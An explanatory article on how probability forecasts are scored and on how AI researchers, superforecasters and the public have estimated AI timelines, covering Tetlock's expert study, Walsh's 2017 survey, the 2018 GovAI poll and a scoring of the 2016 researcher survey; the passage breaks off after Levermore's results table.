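# How well experts and laypeople estimate the probabilities of AI outcomes

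## How probability forecasts are scored, and who counts as an expert

AI researchers, professional forecasters and members of the public have all given probabilities for what AI will do and when. Some questions concern capability, such as the year by which machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone that surveys call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Others concern effects, from lost jobs to human extinction. The answers vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reported that prediction markets put roughly human-level AI in the 2030s, the latest large survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047, and some leaders of AI companies expected it within one to four years.

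These people cannot all be right, and the usual reason for trusting one over another is expertise. Researchers can test whether expertise improves probability estimates. Weather forecasters developed most of the methods for doing this, and psychologists who study political forecasting have gathered much of the evidence.

### Calibration

A single event can seldom show that a probability was wrong. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good, since three in ten such days should be dry. Judging a forecaster's probabilities therefore takes many forecasts. According to Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), over a large number of occasions, it should rain on a fraction p of the days for which the forecast was p. Forecasts that meet this standard are called calibrated, or "reliable" in meteorology,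 so about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen.

To draw a calibration curve, an analyst sorts forecasts into bins by stated probability and plots the share of events in each bin that happened against that probability. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points fall on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the probabilities were too high, and points above it mean they were too low, according to a guide by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists. Analysts often print the number of forecasts next to each point, because a point based on only three forecasts can fall far from the diagonal by chance.

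An early example comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, sorted 85 rain forecasts into five bins:

| Forecast probability of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

It rained more often when the forecasters gave rain a higher probability, so their forecasts were informative. But from 20% upwards they overestimated the chance of rain, and when they were nearly sure of rain, it came half the time. Overconfidence looks different on the plot. An overconfident forecaster's probabilities are too close to 0% and 100%, so events given 10% might happen 25% of the time and events given 90% only 75% of the time. The curve is therefore too flat and crosses the diagonal somewhere in the middle.

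Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, anyone can be perfectly calibrated by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every morning, without looking at the sky.

### The Brier score

Brier's paper is better known for the score that bears his name. In its usual modern form it is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

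$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t - y_t)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier originally added the squared errors for both outcomes, such as rain and no rain, which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question. Several of the best-known tournament papers use his scale, so their scores need halving before they can be compared with scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

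Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they thought. His does the job. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *p*. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the reported probability, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

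In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts, for which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Let $n_k$ be the number of forecasts at the value $P_k$, $f_k$ the share of those events that happened, and $\bar{f}$ the share that happened overall. Then

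$$B = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k - f_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar{f})^2 \;+\; \bar{f}(1-\bar{f})$$

The first term is calibration error, the squared distance of the curve from the diagonal. The second is discrimination, which measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. It is subtracted because good discrimination lowers the score. The third is the inherent uncertainty of the events, which forecasters cannot affect and which is greatest when half of the events happen.

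Take a forecaster who gives 80% to each of ten events, of which six happen. Six squared errors of 0.04 and four of 0.64 average to 0.28. The calibration error is (0.8 − 0.6)², or 0.04. Discrimination is zero, since the forecaster said the same thing every time, and the remaining 0.24 is the uncertainty of the events. Somebody who said 60% throughout would have scored 0.24. A third person, who gave 90% to five of the events, all of which happened, and 30% to the other five, of which one did, would have done far better:

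| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% for five, 30% for five | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The third forecaster is slightly miscalibrated and much more useful than the second, who is calibrated to perfection.

The first forecaster scored worse than someone who says 50% every time, but ten events are weak evidence of poor forecasting. If 80% had been the right probability for every event, six or fewer would still have happened about 12% of the time. With 60 successes in 100 independent events, the corresponding chance would be about four in a million. Many claims about who forecasts AI well rest on not many more than ten questions.

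Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. If an event happens 2% of the time, a person who always says 2% gets a Brier score of about 0.02 without any skill. The Joint Working Group warns that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good score. Meteorologists account for this by comparing a forecaster's score with that of a reference forecast, such as the long-run average, on the same events.

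### Ranges, dates and the direction of an error

Many AI forecasts are numbers or dates, such as a score next June on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems for AI systems) or the year of HLMI. The forecaster gives a range and says how sure he is that it contains the answer. These forecasts are checked by coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value. Over many 90% ranges, coverage should be about 90%. If it is only 60%, the ranges were too narrow for what the forecaster knew, which is another form of overconfidence. Small samples can mislead here too, since ten well-calibrated 90% ranges will contain seven or fewer of the true values about 7% of the time.

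A forecaster can also game coverage, reaching 90% by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one. To account for width, statisticians use the continuous ranked probability score. They take the gap between the forecaster's cumulative probability curve and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value, square it, and integrate. The score is in the units of the thing forecast, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the size of the miss. Siegert applied it to computer forecasts of European summer temperatures, made one to three months ahead, for 27 summers. The forecasts scored 0.138 degrees, against 0.22 for quoting the historical spread every year and 0.18 for a simple projection from the previous summer.

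Long-range forecasts are also hard to score because many of their dates have not yet passed. If a researcher gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2060, only the first estimate can be checked now. When a milestone arrives decades earlier than forecast, the error is visible at once, but if it is going to arrive decades late, nobody can know until the forecast date has passed. An early count of errors will therefore tend to find more forecasts that were too late than too early, even if both errors turn out to be equally common.

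The direction of an error and overconfidence are separate faults. A group can expect AI to advance later or sooner than it does and still give ranges of a sensible width. A forecaster can also miss constantly without leaning in either direction. In a sample of ten temperature forecasts in the meteorologists' guide, the forecasts missed by 2.8 degrees on average, but the average error was only 0.8 degrees on the warm side because most of the misses cancelled out. If outcomes miss the forecast ranges about equally often above and below, the ranges were too narrow. If the misses all fall on one side, the whole forecast was too high or too low, and widening the ranges would only have hidden the mistake.

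In discussions of AI, people use the word "optimism" for both the belief that AI will advance fast and the belief that its effects will be good. The second is better called favourable expectation. Someone who expects high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within five years and thinks it will probably end in disaster is an optimist in the first sense and a pessimist in the second. Readers therefore can't interpret a finding that experts are "more optimistic than the public" unless they know which belief it refers to.

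### Why AI questions are hard to score

Weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day, but the best-known questions about AI are still open. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts (those whose outcomes are known) among the field's main weaknesses. The forecasts that have resolved mostly cover narrower questions and shorter periods, so a good record on them doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts about HLMI.

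The resolved questions also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because their outcomes are correlated. If language models improve faster than expected in some year, they will probably exceed the forecasts in mathematics, programming and law all at once, which can make a well-calibrated group look badly biased. When each pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, the average result over *n* questions carries about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.3, forty questions provide about as much information as three independent ones, and adding more questions from the same period can't raise that number above 3.4. The 12% in the worked example assumed independence. With correlated events, luck alone would produce a bad-looking result more often.

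A forecast can only be scored if it is worded so that people can agree afterwards on whether it came true. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues observe that most attempts to forecast AI have fared poorly, and suggest that vague targets may be to blame, since no instrument measures how close the world is to machine intelligence. They give chess as a counterexample. Chess had a settled measure in its ratings, and in 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass Garry Kasparov's level in 1997. Benchmarks are the closest thing AI now has to chess ratings, but Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that systems score so near the top that the test no longer separates them.

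Forecasts in the cited survey depend heavily on how the outcome is defined. The same researchers put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2047 and the full automation of labour at 2116. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference between what machines can do and what employers will have them do. But the date a journalist reports for "when AI will match humans" will differ by 69 years depending on which definition they use.

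Vague wording also makes it easier for forecasters to avoid being proved wrong. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, the psychologists Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, and that forecasters defend failed predictions with stock claims that the event almost happened or will still happen. The second defence is especially useful for predictions about AI, because forecasters can always say that only their timing was wrong.

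### The three groups, and what a fair comparison needs

Studies of AI forecasts mostly compare AI experts, superforecasters and lay respondents. AI experts have professional knowledge of AI, but studies differ in whom they count. A study may count only published machine-learning researchers, as a widely cited 2016 survey did, or it may also include company staff or specialists in AI policy. Superforecasters have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitics, and do not need special knowledge of AI. Lay respondents are members of the public not selected for AI knowledge or forecasting skill.

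Comparing these groups is difficult, partly because they all need to answer the same questions. DellaVigna and Pope (2016) made such a comparison outside AI in *Predicting Experimental Results*. They asked 208 academic experts to predict the results of 15 experimental treatments and compared their answers with those of doctoral students, undergraduates, business students and an online sample.

Experts and laypeople also need to answer at the same time, with the same information. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) shows how much timing matters. In the second year of the tournament, people who worked alone and without training scored 0.23 in the first week of a question and 0.13 in the last (on the scale from 0 to 1). Superforecasters scored 0.125 in the first week, so an ordinary forecaster who answered late was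 about as accurate as a superforecaster who answered early. If a study asks experts in January and the public in June, the public's scores will partly reflect news that the experts didn't have.

The groups being compared should also have the same incentives. A survey respondent who spends half a minute on a question and never hears about it again has less reason to be careful than a tournament player whose score appears on a leaderboard.

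The last condition, and the easiest to overlook, is that individuals should be compared with individuals and group averages with group averages. If two people give an event probabilities of 90% and 50%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The average of their forecasts, 70%, scores 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts. This holds for any number of people, so an averaged forecast always scores at least as well as its members do on average, and its advantage grows with their disagreement. Medians usually behave similarly. So when the median of a thousand lay respondents beats a typical expert, the whole advantage may come from averaging. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem. To set human baselines for AI forecasting systems, it gave the public and superforecasters the same 200 questions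 with the same due date, and took the median of each group. A 2022 tournament likewise gave AI specialists and superforecasters the same questions.

### Tetlock's study of political experts

The main reason to doubt that people who know a subject give better probabilities about it is a study by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of the research on forecasting tournaments. The study ran from 1984 to 2003, and he published it in 2005 as the book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Tetlock's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, 284 experts made about 28,000 predictions, and they included professors, government officials and journalists, with politics ranging from Marxist to libertarian. Collins's detailed summary, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that most had a doctorate and that they had worked in their field for an average of 12 years.

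A typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election, or growth falling below, within or above a given band. The expert divided ten points among the three. Most questions looked one, three or five years ahead, and experts answered both inside and outside their own specialism. Tetlock scored their forecasts on calibration and discrimination and compared them with forecasts from some very simple methods. One of these, known as the dart-throwing chimpanzee, gave each of the three outcomes the same probability.

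The experts did only slightly better than the chimpanzee. They did slightly worse than rules that predicted more of the same, and formal statistical models beat them by a wide margin. They were also overconfident. Interviewed for Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that when experts were 90% sure of something it happened about 70% of the time. A press review of *Superforecasting*, his later book with Dan Gardner, gives the errors at both ends: about 15% of the events that the experts had called impossible or nearly so did happen, and about 27% of the "sure things" did not. Since they went wrong at the top and the bottom alike, this is overconfidence in the strict sense and cannot be put down to a lean in one direction. (The review counts 82,361 predictions. That is close to three times 28,000, so it presumably counts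 each of the three probabilities separately.)

Specialists forecast no better in their own field than outside it, and years of experience made no difference. Knowledge raised confidence more than accuracy. Louis Menand wrote, in a review quoted in the blog post *Rats smarter than Yale undergrads* (2012), that a little knowledge may improve a forecaster but a great deal can make him less reliable.

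The experts' accuracy varied with their style of thinking. Borrowing from the essayist Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called those who explain everything with one big idea hedgehogs, and those who piece together many smaller ones foxes. Foxes were better calibrated and discriminated better, and hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions within their own field. When events surprised them, Collins notes, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was still about as accurate as the average of the foxes', so comparing only the group averages would have hidden the difference between the two. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs because their large errors went in different directions and cancelled.

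The study does not support the claim that experts know nothing, though people often cite it as proof. Tetlock also tested undergraduates at Berkeley, and the experts beat them easily. This is the only comparison in the book that resembles one between experts and laypeople. In Collins's account, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that the contest favoured the chimpanzee (random guessing) because the questions were hard and the answer options already ruled out anything silly, such as growth of a million per cent. His objection is reasonable, but it does not explain why simple extrapolation beat the experts. A post on Econlib (2005) concluded that experts should stop overreaching, and Tetlock told 80,000 Hours in *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret* that using the book to dismiss expert opinion on Brexit was "a somewhat dangerous misreading".

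A more serious limitation is that the experts had little reason to try hard, because Tetlock had to promise them anonymity and there were no public winners or losers. Tetlock and colleagues later conceded that the study was not designed to bring out people's best performance. It also included no AI researchers. Still, it gives reason to presume that knowing a field and estimating probabilities about its future are different skills, and that anyone who claims AI experts have both should show the experts' forecasting record.

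### How the superforecasters came to light

Tetlock's results reached the US intelligence community, whose research agency IARPA ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and required a bachelor's degree. Nearly two thirds of the volunteers had some postgraduate training, so even the project's ordinary forecasters were not typical laypeople.

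After the first year, the team put its 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, into five elite groups of twelve. These were the first superforecasters. In the second year they beat every other group by a wide margin, whereas their scores should have drifted back towards everyone else's if they had merely been lucky. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports no such decline two years running. Part of the gain probably came from working in teams, which improved the accuracy of ordinary forecasters too. A superforecaster who answers a survey alone may therefore do less well than the tournament scores suggest.

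*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that accurate forecasters scored well on reasoning tests, were open-minded, spent longer on each question, revised their answers more often and knew more about politics. The finding about political knowledge is slightly at odds with the popular version of Tetlock's first study, and suggests that knowledge helps people who are already careful with probabilities. Overconfidence, the main failing of the earlier experts, had nearly disappeared. Tetlock and colleagues report that its level across the project's forecasters was comparable to that of weather forecasters.

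According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the tournament's questions mostly concerned geopolitical events between a month and a year away, and the organisers picked ones for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Superforecasters' records therefore don't cover the many AI questions that run for decades, concern something that has never happened before, or call for probabilities well under 10%.

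## Predictions of human-level AI by experts and non-experts, 1950 to 2018

People have published predicted dates for human-level AI since 1950, when Alan Turing estimated how well computers would imitate humans by the year 2000. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used these dates to test whether experts predict differently from non-experts. They found no difference, but that result came partly from a misread spreadsheet.

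### Ninety-five published dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

The dates came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint. If someone named the year by which the chance reached 50%, he took that year, and for a group of experts he took the median answer. Some people gave dates only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, and he left those dates unchanged because the list had about as many of one as of the other. He had to use his judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years", which can describe a range or an end date. Under his method, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years"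 could differ by 50 years.

Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. The experts' dates often differed by fifty years, and Armstrong and Sotala could see no difference between them and the non-experts' dates. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the non-expert ones (39%). The time horizons of the 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 looked similar. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not improve predictions of when human-level AI would arrive.

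They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. The theory failed, as only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the speaker's lifespan fell within five years of the expected death. A rival theory holds that predicting AI in about twenty years makes a researcher's work look relevant without the risk of being proved wrong before retirement. They considered the clustering of predictions weak evidence for this theory.

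### The misread column

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, noticed that the public dataset has no column separating experts from non-experts. According to its *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the dataset does have a column for how each person arrived at the prediction, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions are labelled "expert authority", which seems to mean that the prediction relied on an expert's judgement alone, whether the speaker's own or someone else's. AI researchers who gave reasons for their dates were therefore counted as non-experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made this mistake.

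Five people, including Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil, appear on both sides of the comparison. They account for only a little over 10% of the data, and AI Impacts found about ten clearly dubious labels in all, so the column still provides some information about expertise. But even with perfect labels, the samples were too small to show much, since the 95% margin of error on the gap between 34% and 39% is about ±20 percentage points.

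Armstrong later redid the count with four groups. One group was artificial general intelligence (AGI) researchers, who try to build a machine with broad human-like abilities, while most AI researchers work on narrower tasks.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
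| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, and the people with the least connection to the field gave the latest dates. But this group's results are weak evidence, because its percentages are consistent with a total of eight predictions, so the 50% would be four people.

AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and survey results that had been entered as single predictions. It added some missing predictions, which left 65. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the median year by which people implied that human-level AI was more likely than not: 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2030 for futurists, and 2101 for everyone else. The last two groups had six predictions each.

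The clustering partly survived in Armstrong's recount, where 36% of the predicted dates were still 10 to 25 years after the prediction was made. But such a cluster discredits the predictions only if it persists for decades. Predictions of "twenty years" made in 1970 and 2010 cannot both be right, whereas those made in 2005 and 2010 may be. Most of the predictions in the dataset were made within twenty years of one another. The six made before 1980 gave unusually early dates, all less than 30 years ahead.

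The fifteen failed predictions are even weaker evidence. A prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 42 years away, so any list of failures consists of predictions that AI would come soon. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that comparing failed predictions with all predictions is not the same as comparing old predictions with new ones. A 1970s survey of 63 researchers by the computer scientist Donald Michie is a better guide to earlier opinion. The researchers were less hopeful than the six people who had published early dates, and their answers suggest that most did not expect human-level AI before 2014. If so, the typical researcher of the time was right, and the failed predictions that people remember came from a vocal minority.

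### Who publishes a date

People have more reason to publish an early date than a late one because, as AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out, they tend to state beliefs that they think others lack. The format of a prediction can also exclude late dates. In an example from AI Impacts (2015), people who expect human-level AI after 2050 leave it out when they describe the world before 2050, so nobody records a prediction from them.

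Surveys avoid much of this selection bias because they also reach people who would never have volunteered a date. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements from similar people. About half of the surveys had later median dates than the statements, and the rest had roughly the same medians. AI Impacts estimated the typical difference at about a decade or less.

Selection bias remains even in surveys, because people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to make a career of it. Experts may therefore have been optimistic before they had any expertise. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this makes predictions too early by on the order of decades, although the evidence is mostly the difference between the predictions of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers.

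Armstrong and Sotala also had an argument that does not depend on the spreadsheet. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right. People who predict human-level AI get no such feedback. That is a good reason to expect large errors, but not to expect them in a particular direction. In the surveys that asked both groups, experts gave later dates than the public, which is the opposite of what one would expect if enthusiasm draws people into AI.

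### Walsh's survey of 2017

In January and February 2017, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney, asked three groups the same eight questions. The 200 AI experts were authors from two selective AI conferences. The 101 robotics experts were authors from a leading robotics conference and Fellows of the robotics society of the IEEE, an engineers' association. The 548 non-experts were readers of *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the public. They had followed a link in an article about a program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players.

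Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, defined HLMI as a computer able to match or outdo the typical person in most professions. This definition is easier to meet than the one in the previous section, which covers every task and also requires machines to be cheaper. He asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades.

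| Group | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance | Occupations at risk (mean, of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 | 29.0 |
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 | 31.1 |
| Non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 | 36.5 |

The years are medians. For a 50% chance of HLMI, the non-experts' date was 22 years earlier than the AI experts' and 26 years earlier than the robotics experts'. The experts' dates for a 90% chance, 2109 and 2118, mean little more than "some time after 2100", because the last dated answer on the form was 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never".

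The difference between experts and non-experts was smaller for jobs, but still far larger than chance would explain. The two expert groups did not differ reliably from each other. The 70 occupations came from a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, in which a small workshop of economists and machine-learning researchers had labelled 37 of them as at risk. The median non-expert also chose 37, but the workshop's labels were themselves forecasts, so the match does not show that the non-experts judged well. People who expected HLMI later tended to name fewer occupations, so both answers probably reflect each person's view of how fast AI was moving.

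Walsh suspected that an earlier survey had questioned too many enthusiasts. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had asked 170 people working in AI a similar question, and their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040. The largest group, 72 people, came from an AGI conference, and only 29 were among the most cited authors in AI. The median was within a year of that of Walsh's non-experts and 21 years earlier than that of his AI experts, so the two sets of experts differed about as much as Walsh's experts and non-experts did.

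### The American public in 2018

Walsh's readers were not representative of the public. Most of the site's audience had a degree, and 40% reported an income of at least $100,000. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, of the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), used a more representative sample. In June 2018, the polling company YouGov surveyed American adults for them, then selected and weighted 2,000 respondents to resemble the population. GovAI published the results in 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*.

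The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each. Respondents estimated the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of the report, gives median answers of 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. To compare these forecasts with researchers', Zhang and Dafoe fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2026, compared with 2061 when the same method was applied to researchers surveyed in 2016.

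The 54% median needs a small correction. About one respondent in eight answered "I don't know" to the ten-year question. According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, the analysts replaced these answers with the average of the others, which was 54%. The raw counts in GovAI's *Appendix B* show that the median falls among these replacements, so the "median respondent" had answered "I don't know". Among the 1,743 people who gave an estimate, the median falls in the 40% to 60% band. The correction barely changes the comparison with researchers, but the exact figure means little.

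Technical education made only a modest difference. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave a median of 50% by 2028 and 73% by 2068.

The public expected HLMI sooner than the researchers surveyed in 2016 did, but was less hopeful about its effects. In the same survey of the public, 34% thought HLMI's long-run effect on humanity would be harmful and 27% thought it would be good. The researchers leaned slightly towards expecting a good outcome.

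### Why laypeople expected it sooner

The groups may have been predicting different things. The 2016 researchers had answered a harder question, because *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) used the strict definition of HLMI, which covers every task. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained the gap. They cited a July 2017 pilot survey, which they said had used the researchers' definition, where Americans gave a median probability of 44% by 2027. But the question they quote was about computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", a much lower bar, so the pilot can't show whether the definitions explain the gap.

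A 2019 survey of researchers is a better test because it used a definition close to the public's: machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In that survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), the researchers gave a 50% chance by 2060. The same team gave the strict definition to 49 people from the 2016 survey, who now gave a 50% chance by 2076. If the wording caused all of that difference, it would account for 16 years, less than half of the 34 years between the public and the researchers who were given the easier definition. Wording can't explain Walsh's gap, since his groups read the same definition.

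People can still read the same words differently. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, Zhang suggested that the public may have a different idea of what AI is and may not know what AI research involves. The question may also have led people to imagine modest abilities, since its example of a task was asking the sort of common-sense questions that travel agents ask. A later US survey suggests that many people do not clearly distinguish such terms. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports median guesses of two years until AGI, five until human-level AI, and five until superintelligence. Many specialists use the first two terms for much the same thing and reserve the third for something far beyond human ability.

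The way Walsh recruited his non-experts may explain part of his result. They had just read an article about a machine beating poker champions, which also discussed Frey and Osborne's work on automation. The article could easily have made them expect faster progress in AI and think more jobs were at risk. But YouGov's respondents did not volunteer because of an article about AI, and they gave even earlier dates. Recruitment therefore probably did not create the gap between Walsh's experts and non-experts, though it may have changed its size.

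The third explanation is that people who have no idea often answer near 50%. On a question about the next ten years, such answers look like a belief that HLMI is close. The survey offered seven probability bands, and people choosing among them at random would average 50%, close to the observed 54%. Each respondent also rated the ten-year likelihood of five global risks from a list of 15, and the average for every risk fell between 45% and 69%. The ten-year HLMI figure therefore contains very little information.

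The habit of answering 50% is less able to explain the public's fifty-year forecast. Nearly half of those who answered gave HLMI more than a 95% chance by 2068. If they had kept answering 50%, the public's forecast would have been close to that of the researchers, who gave HLMI a 50% chance by about 2060. The habit also doesn't explain Walsh's result, because he supplied the probabilities and asked for the years.

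Question format also affected experts. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues found that researchers gave timelines 57% shorter when the question supplied the probability than when it supplied the year. The public in 2018 answered only in the second format, which produced later dates from researchers. Comparing both groups in that format alone would probably have widened the gap between them.

There is fairly strong evidence that laypeople in 2017 and 2018 expected human-level AI sooner than experts did, but the size of the gap is uncertain. It was about two decades when both groups answered an identical question. The pattern did not last, and a monthly panel that began in 2025 has found that the public expects slower progress than experts do.

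### Which forecasts can be judged by now

As of December 2026, no machine could do most human professions as well as a typical person, so the fifteen predictions that had failed by 2012 are still wrong, and later ones have failed too. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues knew of 19 surveys on the date of HLMI since 1972. The overall forecast in every one was later than 2030, so none of these forecasts can be judged yet.

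Walsh's non-experts gave HLMI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, so its absence hardly counts against them. The American public gave it a 50% chance by 2026, which earns a worse Brier score of 0.25 on that single question. Walsh's AI experts, whose chance reached 10% only in 2035, would score below 0.01 for 2026. However, the question put to the public was about 2028, and the 2026 date comes from fitted curves.

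The forecasts of jobs at risk of automation run to 2037 and may never be properly scored. An occupation can be "at risk" without anyone automating it, and Walsh's question did not include a test for deciding afterwards who was right.

The main disagreement, between the non-experts' median of 2039 and the AI experts' median of 2061, also remains unresolved. If HLMI arrives before 2050, the non-experts' median will have been closer, and if it arrives later, the experts' will. Researchers' forecasts have since moved towards the earlier date, though this doesn't show which group was right. The median of 2047 that Sarma and colleagues cite from the latest large survey is nearer to the non-experts' median in Walsh's survey than to the experts', even though the latest survey used the stricter definition of HLMI.

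## The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, scored against what happened

The forecasts of human-level AI in the previous section are still open. But in 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues also asked researchers about 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to winning a mathematics contest. The researchers expected AI to manage 20 of them within ten years, a period that ended in the summer of 2026.

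### The survey

Grace's team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 352 of them (21%) replied. Of the respondents, 82% worked in academia.

A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The task descriptions were fairly exact. For example, a robot had to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee, and an essay for a high-school history class had to earn high marks and get past plagiarism detectors.

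One group of respondents gave the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other group gave the chance that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Nobody answered for all 32 tasks, and some tasks had as few as 24 respondents across the two groups.

### Levermore's scoring

Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities checked the forecasts in February 2023 and published the results in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023). He used only the first group's answers, because none of the second group's dates had arrived.

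For each task he took the median year at each of the three probabilities. He then asked whether anyone had publicly done the task by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Because a feasible task might still take a laboratory a year to do, he counted forecasts for the first five and a half years.

He then had to turn dates into probabilities, which he did by rounding down. The researchers had given AI a 10% chance of writing good Python code within three years and a 50% chance within ten, so he scored that forecast as 10%. Tasks that had not yet reached 10% he rounded up to it. Grouping the tasks in his table by the resulting probability gives this:

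| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Done by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| 50% | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

Levermore interpolated between the dates by eye and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine tasks to be done. He judged that ten had been done, with a 90% range of 7 to 15.

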